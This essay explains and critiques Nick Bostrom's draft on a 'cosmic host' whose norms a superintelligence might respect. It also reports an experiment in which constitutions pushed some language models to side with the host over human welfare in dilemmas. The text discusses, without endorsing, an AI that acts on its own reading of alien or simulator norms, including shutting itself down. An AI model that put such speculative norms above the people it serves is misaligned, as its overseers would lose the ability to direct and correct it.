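# Nick Bostrom's "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" and its critics

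## What is the cosmic host, and why does Bostrom think it probably exists?

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humanity probably shares existence with beings far more powerful than itself, and that this should affect how we build superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. These beings, which he calls the cosmic host, might be advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks they may share norms, and that any superintelligence we create should respect those norms rather than serve human wishes alone. Most research on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, whereas Bostrom asks whether those goals should also take the host's norms into account.

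Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. He now runs a nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. He is best known for the simulation argument, explained below, and for *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that helped make the public aware of the dangers of advanced AI.

"AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" is an unfinished draft. Bostrom labels it a manuscript, version 0.5, and wrote all sixteen pages as nested bullet points, many of them one sentence long. His CV lists it as a working paper, and in August 2026 his website still carried it, tagged as new, with no sign of a later version. He also warns on the site that many of his papers explore what would follow from some set of assumptions, and that his overall views are more tentative than any one paper suggests. Much of this draft fits that description, since he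 qualifies many of its points with "may" or "might". His claim that a cosmic host probably exists is one of the firmer ones.

### The definition

The cosmic host is, in Bostrom's words, an "entity or set of entities whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale". A concordat is an agreement, and the largest scale means all of existence, including any other universes. Its members could be natural or supernatural. Natural members would presumably have superintelligent AI, efficient space travel, probes that copy themselves, and computers able to run vast numbers of simulated human histories. Some might be able to do things that are physically impossible here, because they live where the constants of nature are different.

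A cosmic host need not be good or know that we exist. Bostrom allows for anything from many powers with conflicting aims to a single unified will. Whether powers in conflict could share any norms is a separate question.

### The routes to a host

Bostrom lists several ways a host could exist rather than offering a single proof. Having several raises the odds that at least one holds.

The cosmic host might include simulators, because if we live in a computer simulation, somebody runs it. Support for that possibility comes from *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), in which Bostrom imagined technologically mature civilisations running "ancestor simulations", re-creations of human history so detailed that the people in them are conscious. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth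 of its processing power for one second. A civilisation with many such computers could therefore produce far more simulated people than ever lived outside simulations.

Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that survive to reach that level of technology, i the fraction of those that take an interest in ancestor simulations, and n the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then:

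(p × i × n) / (p × i × n + 1)

Because n is enormous, this fraction is close to one unless p or i is close to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of civilisations survive, 1% of the survivors are interested, and each of those runs a million simulations. The product is 100, so about 99% of people like us would live in simulations. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must be true: almost all civilisations fail to reach the necessary technology, almost none that reach it care to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one.

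The argument gives no way to choose among these possibilities. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among them, which gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of about a third. When a podcast host pressed him for the odds in 2025, in Young and Profiting's *How Entrepreneurs Can Win in an AI-Dominated World*, he declined to give a number but called it a very serious possibility. So the case for simulators is not enough on its own to show that a cosmic host probably exists.

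Bostrom's argument relies more on the size of the universe. Space is infinite if it is flat or open (meaning it does not curve back on itself like the surface of a ball), is much the same everywhere, and does not wrap around in a way that would bring a traveller back to the start. An infinite universe, Bostrom writes, is home to infinitely many civilisations, infinitely many of them extremely advanced. This assumes that the chance of an advanced civilisation arising in a given region is more than zero, which our own existence largely supports. A finite universe could still be large enough to make advanced civilisations likely, but this argument is less secure. If nearly every civilisation destroys itself at about our stage, even a large finite universe might contain no host.

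Bostrom is more cautious about the observable universe. It is big enough that it might contain extraterrestrial civilisations, but he thinks it very far from certain that it does, and "arguably not even likely". The hosts that this argument makes probable are outside the observable universe.

There may also be other universes. Some theories of cosmic inflation, the rapid early expansion of space, predict a vast or infinite number of them. String theory seems to allow a vast number of vacuum states, each of which might correspond to a universe. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens on some branch of reality, including outcomes that lead to advanced civilisations. Bostrom hesitates over this interpretation because its branches carry different weights, corresponding to what we would ordinarily call probabilities. If the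 branches with advanced civilisations mostly have low weight, perhaps they should count for little in our decisions. The interpretation would then make it near certain that a host exists somewhere without changing what he calls the "expected amount" of host.

In two sentences on supernatural beings, Bostrom notes that some religious views support their existence and that a powerful deity would fit the definition of a cosmic host. He does not argue for any of those views, so this possibility supports the existence of a cosmic host only to the extent that the reader already believes in such a deity.

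The last candidate is the superintelligence that humans may create. Bostrom points out that this host's existence depends on what we do, and that if it arrives soon enough, some parts of our lives, "perhaps almost all", might take place in its presence. It fits oddly on the list because the paper's practical advice is about how to design a superintelligence that respects a host, and a host that exists only because of that design cannot have been there beforehand to set the terms.

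### Counting observers

Bostrom adds a consideration that could raise the probability of a host without being a route to one. It comes from anthropics, the study of what you can infer from your existence and from not knowing which observer you are. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they imply. If two theories fit the data equally well and one implies a thousand times as many observers, you should favour it a thousand to one. SIA therefore favours big, crowded universes, where one would expect to find hosts.

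Bostrom notes that other theories of anthropics reject SIA. One reason someone might reject it is that, if the thousand were a trillion, the rule would all but settle a question of cosmology before anyone had made an astronomical observation.

He also uses a thought experiment to show how the many-worlds interpretation might matter after all. A fair quantum coin flip decides whether a simulator arises. If one does, it produces vast numbers of simulations. Bostrom gives no figure for "vast", so suppose the simulator makes 1,000 simulated copies of each original observer. If you have the experiences that the originals and copies all share, how likely are you to be one of the copies?

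If only one outcome of the flip is real, and we set SIA aside, there is a 1/2 chance that a simulator exists. If it does, 1,000 of every 1,001 observers are copies, so the probability of being a copy is 1/2 × 1,000/1,001, or about 50%.

Now suppose many-worlds is true. Both outcomes happen, each on a branch with weight 1/2. The 1,000 copies exist on only one branch, so their total weight is 1/2 × 1,000 = 500. The originals exist on both branches, so their total weight is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The chance that you are a copy in the simulation is therefore 500/501, about 99.8%. You can also be sure that the simulator exists, whereas without many-worlds there was only a 50% chance that it did.

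The stipulation about SIA matters because someone who accepts SIA gets 500/501 in the single-world case too, since the outcome with 1,001 observers counts 1,001 times as heavily as the outcome with one. Many-worlds therefore makes a difference only to people who reject SIA. The result also depends on giving each observer the full weight of their branch. If you instead divide a branch's weight among its observers, the copies together get a little under half the total weight, and the answer drops back to about 50%. Bostrom does not defend his way of counting in the draft, so he gives readers who prefer the other way no reason to accept his result.

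Bostrom qualifies his own count by noting that the expected number of copies, weighted by branch, is 500 per original whether or not many-worlds is true. Someone who values outcomes impersonally, caring how much of something there is and not where they are in it, may therefore have no immediate reason to act differently. But the 99.8% figure could matter to someone whose values are tied to their own branch.

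### A host that could know of us

Bostrom's definition is so broad that anyone who accepts an infinite universe, a God, or a large enough multiverse has already accepted that a cosmic host exists. We would still like to know whether the host has anything to do with us, and the candidates differ greatly in this respect.

A simulator would have the closest connection. It made our world, can monitor everything in it and can interfere at will, though Bostrom notes that the purpose of the simulation might require it to hold back. The God of many religions would be in a similar position. A civilisation far outside the observable universe, or in another universe, receives no signal from here and could at most infer that creatures roughly like us probably exist somewhere. Bostrom concedes that if intelligent life is sparse, some regions, possibly including ours, may be physically inaccessible to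 every member of the host. He thinks such a host might still have influence here if each side adjusts its choices to what it predicts the other will do, but that mechanism is much more delicate than direct physical control.

The arguments that do most to make a host probable give it the weakest connection to us. An infinite universe makes it close to certain that distant civilisations exist, but they would be out of reach. A host with direct access to our world would require the simulation hypothesis to be true, a deity, or an advanced civilisation nearby. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom puts the probability of the simulation hypothesis at about one in three. He may well be right that there is probably a cosmic host, but the claim that there is probably one that can see what we do would need a separate argument, which the draft does not contain.

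Powerful neighbours might also take no interest in us. *what can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, collects proposals from the literature on extraterrestrial life in which advanced civilisations hide from one another, adopt a policy of non-interference, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough to compute more efficiently. None of these is well supported, but neither is the assumption that advanced civilisations want to influence others' affairs. The essay also suggests that reasoning and simulation alone may not establish whether a host exists, and that we may need evidence from searches for alien life. That seems right for the versions of the host that would matter most to us, because an argument from the size of the universe can show that somebody exists, but not that they are nearby or paying attention.

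### Where the idea came from

Bostrom discussed a similar idea in his 2003 simulation paper. He remarked that simulators would be like gods to the people they simulate, and that they might themselves be simulated, with many levels of simulation stacked on one another. He imagined a "naturalistic theogony", a genealogy of the gods with nothing supernatural in it. Nobody could be sure of living at the fundamental level, so everybody would have to consider the possibility that simulators will reward or punish them, perhaps on moral criteria. Even the civilisation at the fundamental level would therefore have a reason to behave well, and knowing this would give everyone else more reason to do so. The result might be a kind of universal ethical imperative that it is in everyone's interest to obey. But he also wrote that the practical implications of living in a simulation are "not all that radical",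 and that ordinary empirical study remains our best guide. He gave much the same advice on the 2025 podcast, adding that some humility might be appropriate.

Bostrom introduced the name in another working paper, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022). There he treats morality as similar to law and custom, a set of norms that communities develop. Because communities sit inside larger communities, their norms do too. A family has its rules within those of a profession or a town, which has its own within those of a civilisation. At the top, he suggests, there might be norms established by a cosmic host, which he defines in almost the same words he used two years later. He guesses that the host would mostly want modesty and cooperation from us. For example, he says that rescuing a bumble bee that has strayed into your house is a way to "play C with the great unknown", where C is the cooperative move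 in game theory.

Bostrom says little about AI in the 2022 text. He asks whether we should build AI that wants to be a good cosmic citizen, and he lists the implications for AI among questions for future research. He takes up those implications in the 2024 draft. There he also makes his case for the host's existence, having mostly said in the earlier paper only that it might exist.

In interviews in 2025, Bostrom listed the cosmic host as the fourth of four challenges raised by advanced AI. In an earlier interview, given during a global AI summit in Britain, he had named three clusters of issues: alignment, so that AI does not harm us; governance, so that we do not use AI to harm each other; and the moral status of digital minds, so that we do not harm the AIs. European Business Magazine ran that interview under the headline *AI Will Kill 90% of Humans by 2045 Unless We Act Now*, but he does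 not make that forecast in the text.

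## Why should a superintelligence respect the norms of beings we have never met?

Even if a cosmic host exists, it does not follow that an AI we build should care what the host wants. Bostrom tries to get from one claim to the other in the middle sections of his draft. Written out as numbered premises, his argument runs:

1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. Some parts of the cosmos, perhaps including ours, may lie outside its direct control.
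3. The host may still care what happens there.
4. It may have indirect influence there.
5. Its members may share norms.
6. If they do, we have both prudential reasons (reasons of self-interest) and moral reasons to respect those norms.
7. We therefore have reason to design any superintelligence we build so that it becomes a good cosmic citizen.

Bostrom offers premises 2 to 5 only as possibilities and assigns them no probabilities. The LessWrong essay of March 2026 lays out a similar series of assumptions, each depending on the earlier ones. Rationality must be a useful way to think about alien and artificial minds. Some advanced civilisations must be able to coordinate on a large scale, and must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must give us moral or prudential reasons, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each of these five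 assumptions had a 70% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the probability that all five were true would be about 17%. Some versions of the argument need fewer assumptions, however. For example, a version that involves only a single deity doesn't need the assumption about coordination.

### Influence without control

Even a host that could reach us might choose not to control us. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it. They still hope the child will choose the farm, but they don't use the serum because they respect the child's autonomy.

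The host might care about creatures beyond its control out of benevolence or because of its dealings with other powers. If power A believes that power B will predict how humans act and adjust its conduct accordingly, A has a stake in human behaviour even if it cares nothing for humans.

Bostrom describes two ways a host could turn such concern into influence. In the first, the host bases its actions in places it controls on its model of what we do here. Suppose we care about animals everywhere, and a distant civilisation rules a planet full of them. It treats them well only if it predicts that creatures like us would respect one of its wishes. We never exchange signals with it, but if its predictions are accurate, our respecting the wish correlates with good treatment for the animals.

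Decision theorists disagree about whether that gives us a reason to act. In causal decision theory, only the effects of an act count, and nothing we do affects that planet. Evidential decision theory counts whatever the act is evidence for, which here includes how the animals are treated. Bostrom's mechanism requires something like evidential decision theory.

The host may also be able to reach us later, even if it can't now. We might meet a more advanced civilisation or build a superintelligence that joins the host, or whatever held the host back might no longer apply (some religions hold that God judges souls after death). This requires only ordinary cause and effect, provided the host can find out how we behaved.

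A power may also matter to us through an intermediary. In his 2022 paper, Bostrom gives the example of a worker whom only a junior manager can reward or punish. The worker still benefits from knowing what the senior manager wants, because that affects how the junior manager will respond.

### How norms could form

Bostrom compares cosmic norms to the rules of a social club or the Geneva Convention. He sees several ways the host's members could come to share norms, even if they start with different aims.

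Societies with AI advisers and the means to redesign themselves could drift towards the same values from very different starting points. Human societies have not converged much, but Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence against convergence, because the technology that might drive it is still to come. He even suggests that AIs that don't turn out as their makers intended might nearly all go wrong in the same direction, which would produce similar minds on many planets.

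Members of the cosmic host could develop norms through contact, as humans do, or coordinate without ever meeting if each adjusts its choices to what it predicts the others will do. How well this second method works depends on how closely their choices match. Suppose two civilisations can each give up 1 unit so that the other gains 3, and let q be the probability that the other makes the same choice as you. An evidential reasoner expects 3q − 1 from giving and 3(1 − q) from refusing, so giving is better only when q is above two thirds. At 90%, it expects 1.7 from giving and 0.3 from refusing. At 50%, it expects 0.5 from giving and 1.5 from refusing, so it doesn't cooperate. Nobody knows what q would be for us and an alien civilisation.

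The LessWrong essay is more doubtful about all of this. It distinguishes norms from domination, where a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. Neighbouring civilisations could negotiate, but messages would take so long that many dealings would effectively be one-shot, and neither side could check what the other did deep inside its own territory. A strong civilisation might settle for influence over distant regions, but only if that took fewer resources than conquest. The essay regards mutual modelling as the most speculative mechanism, since very different minds may be unable to predict one another. Without it, long delays would favour unions of a few star systems, or simple rules that could stay the same for ages. The essay leaves simulators and other universes out of this analysis but concedes that they might matter more than the rest.

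It also questions whether aliens would be rational in a sense we would recognise. It cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, who argues that evolution does not tend towards human-like intelligence, and that dolphins and octopuses lack radio telescopes because they do not need them. A species could suit its environment perfectly and have no moral concepts.

Not every advanced civilisation would try to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg, two researchers cited in the essay, argue that even a society that prefers to stay at home will produce splinter groups that leave once travel takes few resources. Haqq-Misra and Baum, by contrast, point to limits on energy and materials and to the difficulty of coordinating across light years. The futurist John Smart suggests that advanced civilisations might avoid contact on principle, because messages would make the receivers more like the senders and reduce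 the diversity of minds.

These doubts weaken the argument less than they first seem to, because Bostrom's definition of the host already excludes most civilisations that hide, sleep or keep to themselves. In an infinite universe, some civilisations that reason and expand will remain. But they may be a small minority of advanced civilisations, and Bostrom points out that a small minority's preferences would have a weaker moral claim on us.

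### The reasons to comply

If cosmic norms exist, the prudential reason to respect them is that doing so may affect what happens to us or to things we care about. The strength of this reason depends on how much influence the host has. The moral reasons could apply even if the host can do nothing to us, and Bostrom gives three possible grounds for them.

The constitutive ground is that cosmic norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is. This draws on Bostrom's 2022 account, which identifies a society's moral norms with its patterns of praise and blame, corrected for obvious errors. In his example, a person accused of breaking a local rule can reply that the rule is not binding because it conflicts with a higher one. The host's norms would be the highest of all. Anyone who thinks moral truth is independent of what any community accepts will reject this ground.

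The derivative ground relies on our ordinary moral reasons to defer to others. Suppose you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who all want the window open. Bostrom argues that you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to force it shut. Similarly, a guest may have reason to follow odd house rules, and a new immigrant may have reason to obey a mildly harmful law even when nobody would notice a violation.

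The epistemic ground suits people who reject the constitutive one. If moral truth does not depend on agreement, the host is more likely than we are to know it, since it far surpasses us in nearly every other kind of knowledge. Bostrom asks why a single species with a "troubled history" should be a better judge than the average member of the host. He compares considering the host's view to asking how a disinterested observer would see a dispute you are part of.

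This last ground does not require the host's members to have agreed on anything. But it supports deferring to their moral opinions, which may differ from their norms. A powerful civilisation might know what is right and do what suits it instead, as people often do.

### What a good cosmic citizen does

Bostrom models the good cosmic citizen on a child raised to be a good citizen. As its powers grow, the superintelligence respects the host's norms, cooperates widely and contributes to the common good without pushing its own interests too hard. If members of the host are in conflict, it might act as a neutral country sometimes does in a war, by giving aid, upholding the laws of war and proposing settlements. Bostrom warns that clumsy meddling can make things worse.

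Such a citizen may keep "a certain portion" of the resources it controls for its own purposes. Bostrom gives no figure because the norms would set it, along with how much say each civilisation has in shaping them. He imagines one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy. These schemes would give humanity very different amounts of power, and he says we should not pick the one we like best and insist on it. In 2022 he guessed that our share of influence might be "quite modest". He also wanted the AI to cherish its human parents and look after them in their old age, though he thought even a little care might help them a lot.

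Bostrom's position leaves room for human interests, but he writes that caring only about humans and other earthly beings, or insisting that our norms prevail at any cost, may be "objectionable and unwise". He compares the first attitude to selfishness and the second to the arrogance of someone who tramples on social norms because of their own convictions. He adds that both are arguably worse in our case, given our inferior status.

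The charge of selfishness is plausible even without a cosmic host, as long as there are other beings whose interests count. But it applies only to an AI that cares exclusively about humans. An AI could favour humans and still give other beings' interests some weight, just as most people think parents may put their own children first without treating other children as worthless. The remark about status is harder to defend, since we do not usually judge selfishness more harshly in the weak than in the strong.

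### Missing or unknown norms

The host may have no common norms. Bostrom replies that even enemies can want the same rule. For example, two countries at war may both wish for an arbiter strong enough to make them stop. This shared wish could explain a norm of peace, but it gives little guidance on what a superintelligence should do with a galaxy nobody is fighting over.

Even if norms exist, we may be unable to learn what they require. The train passengers have told you what they want, the householder can explain the rules, and the immigrant can look up the law, but nobody has told us what the host wants. A similar complaint in the LessWrong essay is that humility is sensible but of little practical use until we know which norms to follow.

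Besides modesty and cooperation, Bostrom guessed in 2022 that the host would want us to avoid harming local examples of things it probably cares about, and to secure resources that we later place under the control of cosmic norms. The LessWrong essay proposes five norms that reflective, cooperative civilisations might share:

- keep your beliefs accurate;
- give some weight to every being that matters morally;
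- put the prevention of extreme suffering first;
- cooperate with distant peers to the extent that your choices are linked;
- prefer actions that you can reverse.

These are reasonable guesses, but the essay reaches them by assuming from the start that the agents are cooperative. Human moralists already recommend most of them, so following them would change little. The host's norms would make the most difference where they conflict with ordinary human ethics, which is where we have the least reason to trust our guesses.

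### Power and authority

Bostrom defines the host by its power to get its way, but power alone does not give it moral authority. In the train example, you are stronger than the other passengers, yet you leave the window open because their wishes count. If wishes are what matter, the weak have the same claim as the strong, and the host deserves no special deference for being dominant.

In 2022 Bostrom asked whether his view comes too close to saying that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. He answered that norms protecting the weak can arise, for instance when one elite faction strikes a deal with the public against another. Powerful beings who care about the weak can also use their influence to shape the norms. He added that even if a society adopted the norm "might makes right", abusing the powerless might not become permissible, because our word "permissible"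 may be tied to our norms and not to that society's.

That last reply works against his constitutive ground. If our moral words are tied to our own norms, a host's norms do not determine what is right in our sense of the word, unless our words already refer to those norms without our knowing it.

In *Acausal normalcy*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor leans towards giving more weight to the moral norms of more powerful beings, though somewhat less than in proportion to their power. The LessWrong essay develops the distinction between norms and domination, arguing that if a few powers simply dictate terms, we have more prudential reason to comply but less moral reason.

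### Hosts that want opposite things

The prudential reason has a problem of its own, which is that different possible hosts might reward opposite behaviour. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a host rewards deference, a 20% chance that one punishes it (perhaps because it wants us to think for ourselves), and a 50% chance that no host cares. Let the reward or punishment be worth 10 units, and let deference cost 0.5. The expected value of deferring is:

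0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = +0.5

So deference is worth it. If reward and punishment are equally likely, they cancel out, and only the cost of 0.5 is left.

The result depends on the gap between the two probabilities, which here has to exceed 5 percentage points. If the stakes were 1,000 units, a gap of 0.05 points would be enough, but nobody can estimate the wishes of unknown beings that precisely. Bostrom argued in 2022 that cosmic cooperation is worth some investment if it has even a small chance of working. That follows only if deference is more likely to please a host than to offend one. It probably is, since cooperation benefits agents with many different goals, but this is a judgement about what powerful beings tend to want, and the small chance of a large reward is no evidence for it.

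Bostrom himself is uneasy about this kind of calculation. He suggests that the host may judge how we decide as well as what we decide, that a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong in itself, and that game theory "may be morally suspect". He recommends humility, deference and goodwill instead. This attitude is attractive, but it doesn't settle which host we should defer to.

### Leaving the question to a successor

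A more practical reply is to wait until we hear from the host or come close to matching its knowledge, while preserving our options for using resources and staying willing to use them for moral ends. Bostrom thinks a host might be content with this if it cares mainly about what a later and more powerful civilisation does.

Bostrom also sees that leaving the question to our successor works only if it would follow cosmic norms once it understood them. If the reasons to follow them are prudential, better knowledge should make compliance more likely, although some of these reasons may depend on ignorance. For example, a civilisation that behaves well in case it is simulated may lose that reason if it learns that it is not. If the reasons are moral, the successor must also care about morality, which knowledge does not guarantee. We therefore cannot hand over the whole question, because we would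 still have to decide what kind of successor to build.

The LessWrong essay suggests a gradual version, in which an AI gives cosmic norms a small weight at first and more as evidence for them grows. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a follow-up by the same author from the same month, tested whether written instructions could make language models side with a cosmic host. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea of cooperating with distant agents because they reason as you do.

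The author started with a list of 37 principles based on an early constitution Anthropic wrote for its AI models. Six AI "delegates" proposed amendments. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five represented Kantian, consequentialist, contractualist, virtue-ethical and Kyoto School Buddhist views, and the sixth spoke for the host. A model then merged the amendments into two constitutions, one giving the host 10% credence and the other 90%. Each tested model read a constitution and answered 30 dilemmas drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth, choosing among human welfare, reduced suffering and the host's preferences.

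Google's Gemini 3 Pro sided with the host in 18% of its answers without a constitution and in 35% with the 90% version. With the 10% version, its share fell by 15 points. Anthropic's models changed less. The share rose by 10 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 3, or about one dilemma in thirty, for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 changed many of its answers, but mostly from favoring human welfare to favoring less suffering. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sided with the host less often with the constitution than without it, and GPT-5.4 didn't shift toward the host either.

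A further constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only the advice to choose policies as if similar agents everywhere were choosing too. It moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 26, while the 90% version had moved the successor by 12. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* takes this as a sign that Gemini responds to the decision theory and not just to the cosmic language. But the new constitution also dropped a rule that put preventing severe suffering first. That rule had turned several models against the host in at least one dilemma, so its removal may explain part of the rise.

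The author also gave the models questions that separate evidential from causal decision theory. The 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro towards evidential answers by 29 points, Opus 4.5 by 12 and GPT-5.1 by 6. Opus 4.5's answers thus shifted towards the reasoning behind mutual modelling, but hardly towards siding with a host. OLMo 3.1, an open model, moved towards the host and away from evidential reasoning in one version, so it is doubtful that it had followed the argument.

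In a separate debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be slightly more sympathetic to the host had given up its position by about the twenty-fourth turn. The debate still produced a useful objection, which is that deferring to aliens and deferring to simulators need different justifications. We might defer to aliens simply because they are too strong to defy. Learning that we are simulated would change our understanding of reality, and we would still have to work out what our values mean in a simulation.

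Most of these results come from only three runs per model, on dilemmas that language models wrote. They cannot show whether cosmic norms exist or how a superintelligence would treat them. They do suggest that when an AI is told to respect unspecified norms, much of its behaviour depends on its earlier training, since models from different companies, and even from the same one, applied the same constitution differently. The constitutions were also supplied only in the prompt, and training a model on one might change its behaviour much more.

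## Does the paper argue for building superintelligence sooner?

Bostrom's case for the good cosmic citizen is about what kind of superintelligence to build. Towards the end of his draft, he also asks whether a host would want us to build one at all, and how soon. In the section headings, he writes cautiously that the host "may want us to build superintelligence" and "might favor a short timeline". His argument supports the conclusion that a host would probably dislike delays that risk becoming permanent. Some readers have taken the headings as a sign that he wants developers to hurry, but that goes further than his argument supports.

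### What a host could gain

If the host cannot reach our region directly, its norms have little influence here. Humans mostly don't know what the norms require, often lack the motivation to follow them, and could do little to act on them anyway, since our civilisation is almost powerless beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence would be better at working out the norms and understanding any reasons to comply, and it would have the technology to act on them across a much larger region.

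Bostrom adds the condition that the host must expect our region to go better with a superintelligence than without one. A superintelligence fully aligned with the host would meet this condition almost automatically, because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. It would also judge the host's preference more reliably than we could. Bostrom concedes that creating a superintelligence that then shuts itself down may be worse than never creating one, but he thinks the possibility of shutdown greatly limits how badly things could go for the host.

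A less devoted superintelligence might still be welcome as a trading partner or as a helper in upholding the cosmic order, but a quarrelsome one might be worse than none. The shutdown option doesn't protect against that, because an AI that doesn't care what the host wants would have no reason to use it. If a cooperative superintelligence were worth 10 units to the host and a quarrelsome one −40, the host would want us to go ahead only if the chance of getting a cooperative one was above 80%. Bostrom doesn't estimate that chance, so his argument can show only that the host may want us to go ahead.

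### The passage of time

Delaying superintelligence could matter to a cosmic host because of the wait itself, or because the delay could affect whether we ever build superintelligence and what kind we build. Bostrom tentatively treats the wait as minor, since a century is negligible on an astronomical scale.

A host that cares about creatures alive today might disagree. Bostrom estimates that about 5% of all the humans who ever existed are alive now, and that 1.4% of those now alive, around 60 million, die each year. The last two figures are inconsistent, since 60 million is roughly 0.75% of the about 8 billion people alive, and 1.4% would be more than 110 million. The error doesn't affect the argument, because on either figure a year's deaths amount to less than 0.1% of all the humans who have ever lived. The share is even smaller for animals.

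Bostrom guesses that the number of digital minds, adjusted for sophistication, may double about once a year. At that rate, each year adds about as much digital life as all earlier years combined, so a one-year pause just before superintelligence could at least double the total. He doesn't say whether a host would welcome the increase. It's also unclear what death means for a mind that someone can restart from a stored copy.

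If we live in a simulation, delaying superintelligence might also change how many resources the simulation uses. Delay may reduce the total if the simulation runs until a fixed date, but increase it if the simulation runs until superintelligence arrives. Bostrom cannot tell which applies. In any case, a simulator could decide when superintelligence appears, unless it had some reason to leave the choice to us.

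### The risk of never building it

Bostrom gives much more weight to the possibility that delay means superintelligence is never built. He notes that going slower could sometimes be the surer route, since a race to build it could start a war that permanently destroys our world. But he finds it plausible that most delays raise the risk of never building it, because each year of waiting is another year in which humanity could go extinct or get stuck without it.

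Natural disasters add little to this risk over a few centuries, so he focuses mainly on dangers that humans create. He thinks the current yearly risk of extinction is quite low. He is less sure about the risk of permanent stagnation, because we might not notice the event that made it inevitable, which could happen long before progress stopped. He expects both risks to rise as technology advances. New weapons could make extinction more likely, and automated censorship and lie detection could let a regime suppress dissent more thoroughly than any in history.

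If the two risks together came to 0.5% a year, a ten-year delay would carry a risk of about 4.9%, and a six-month delay about 0.25%. The direct risk of a short pause is therefore small, and the most important question is whether the pause leads to a longer one.

Bostrom illustrates this with two six-month pauses. In one, many developers are racing and the leader is about a year ahead. When the leader works out how to build superintelligence, it voluntarily stops to double-check its safety mechanisms. In the other, shortly before superintelligence becomes possible, anti-AI campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a global moratorium on running any advanced AI models.

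Bostrom thinks a global moratorium is more likely to become permanent than a pause by the leading developer. The leader's pause can last only until competitors catch up, while a global ban leaves no competitor free to continue. The forces that produced a moratorium may also grow stronger while it lasts. Public feeling against AI may harden, and the agencies that enforce the ban may gain power and an interest in keeping and extending their mandate.

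### What a defender of moratoriums could answer

One answer is that if a century is negligible to the host, as Bostrom's own view of time implies, so is a ban that lapses after a century. Only a permanent ban would do the damage he describes, and human institutions rarely last even a thousand years. He could reply that AI surveillance might make a regime far more durable than any before it. That is a reason to worry about how governments enforce a ban, but it doesn't show that a six-month moratorium is likely to become permanent.

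Opinion also need not harden during a pause. Bostrom's later paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which leaves the cosmic host aside, lists ways a pause could backfire. One is that if a pause comes too early, people may instead decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help.

A defender could also object that the voluntary pause depends on a lead that may not exist. Bostrom writes in the 2026 paper that it is unclear who is ahead in AI, and that any lead amounts to a few months. Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He says America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so international coordination is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, the voluntary pause's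 main weakness is that it ends when a rival catches up, even if the safety work is unfinished, though this is also what makes it attractive to Bostrom.

A moratorium could instead end when developers meet a stated condition. In a podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. His proposal is for companies, not a global ban, but a treaty could borrow the idea. Opponents of AI might keep raising the requirements, and Bostrom warns in 2026 that sensible safety criteria could be hard to specify precisely. Still, if the condition is published, people who want to resume development can cite it.

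Carlsmith and Bostrom also disagree about the role of strong institutions. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) counts "capability restraint", the ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it, among three factors that help make advanced AI safe. Bostrom thinks the institutions that could provide such restraint worldwide could also lead to permanent stagnation. Both could be right, since an agency able to stop a dangerous project could also stop a safe one.

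Bostrom's comparison is plausible. If the two pauses are equally long, the global one probably carries more risk of never ending. But he doesn't compare how much each would improve safety, and a host that wants a well-behaved superintelligence would care about that too.

### Would a host want us to solve alignment?

Bostrom thinks delay could have an important effect on the AI's character, though it is unclear whether for better or worse. More time might allow researchers to solve alignment and let the reasons for respecting cosmic norms become more widely known. But computing hardware would keep accumulating during a delay, so a superintelligence that arrived later might have more of it to expand into. It might then become powerful more suddenly, leaving less time to correct mistakes.

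Even if we knew which timeline was best for alignment, we would not know which one the host preferred. An AI aligned with human wishes could be better or worse for the host than a misaligned one. Bostrom thinks what an AI aims for may matter less to the host than how cooperative it is. How cooperative it is could depend on its decision theory and on whether its goals are resource-satiable, meaning they can be mostly met with limited resources.

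Human goals appear to be like this. Bostrom observes that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. The expected number of galaxies is the same in both cases:

1 × 1 = 0.01 × 100 = 1

An agent that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two options. We prefer the guaranteed galaxy because it would give us most of what we want, and the other 99 would add comparatively little. An AI with goals like ours could therefore leave a great deal to others and still get most of what it wants. If failed alignment tends to produce AIs that always want more, a cosmic host would have reason to hope that we succeed at alignment.

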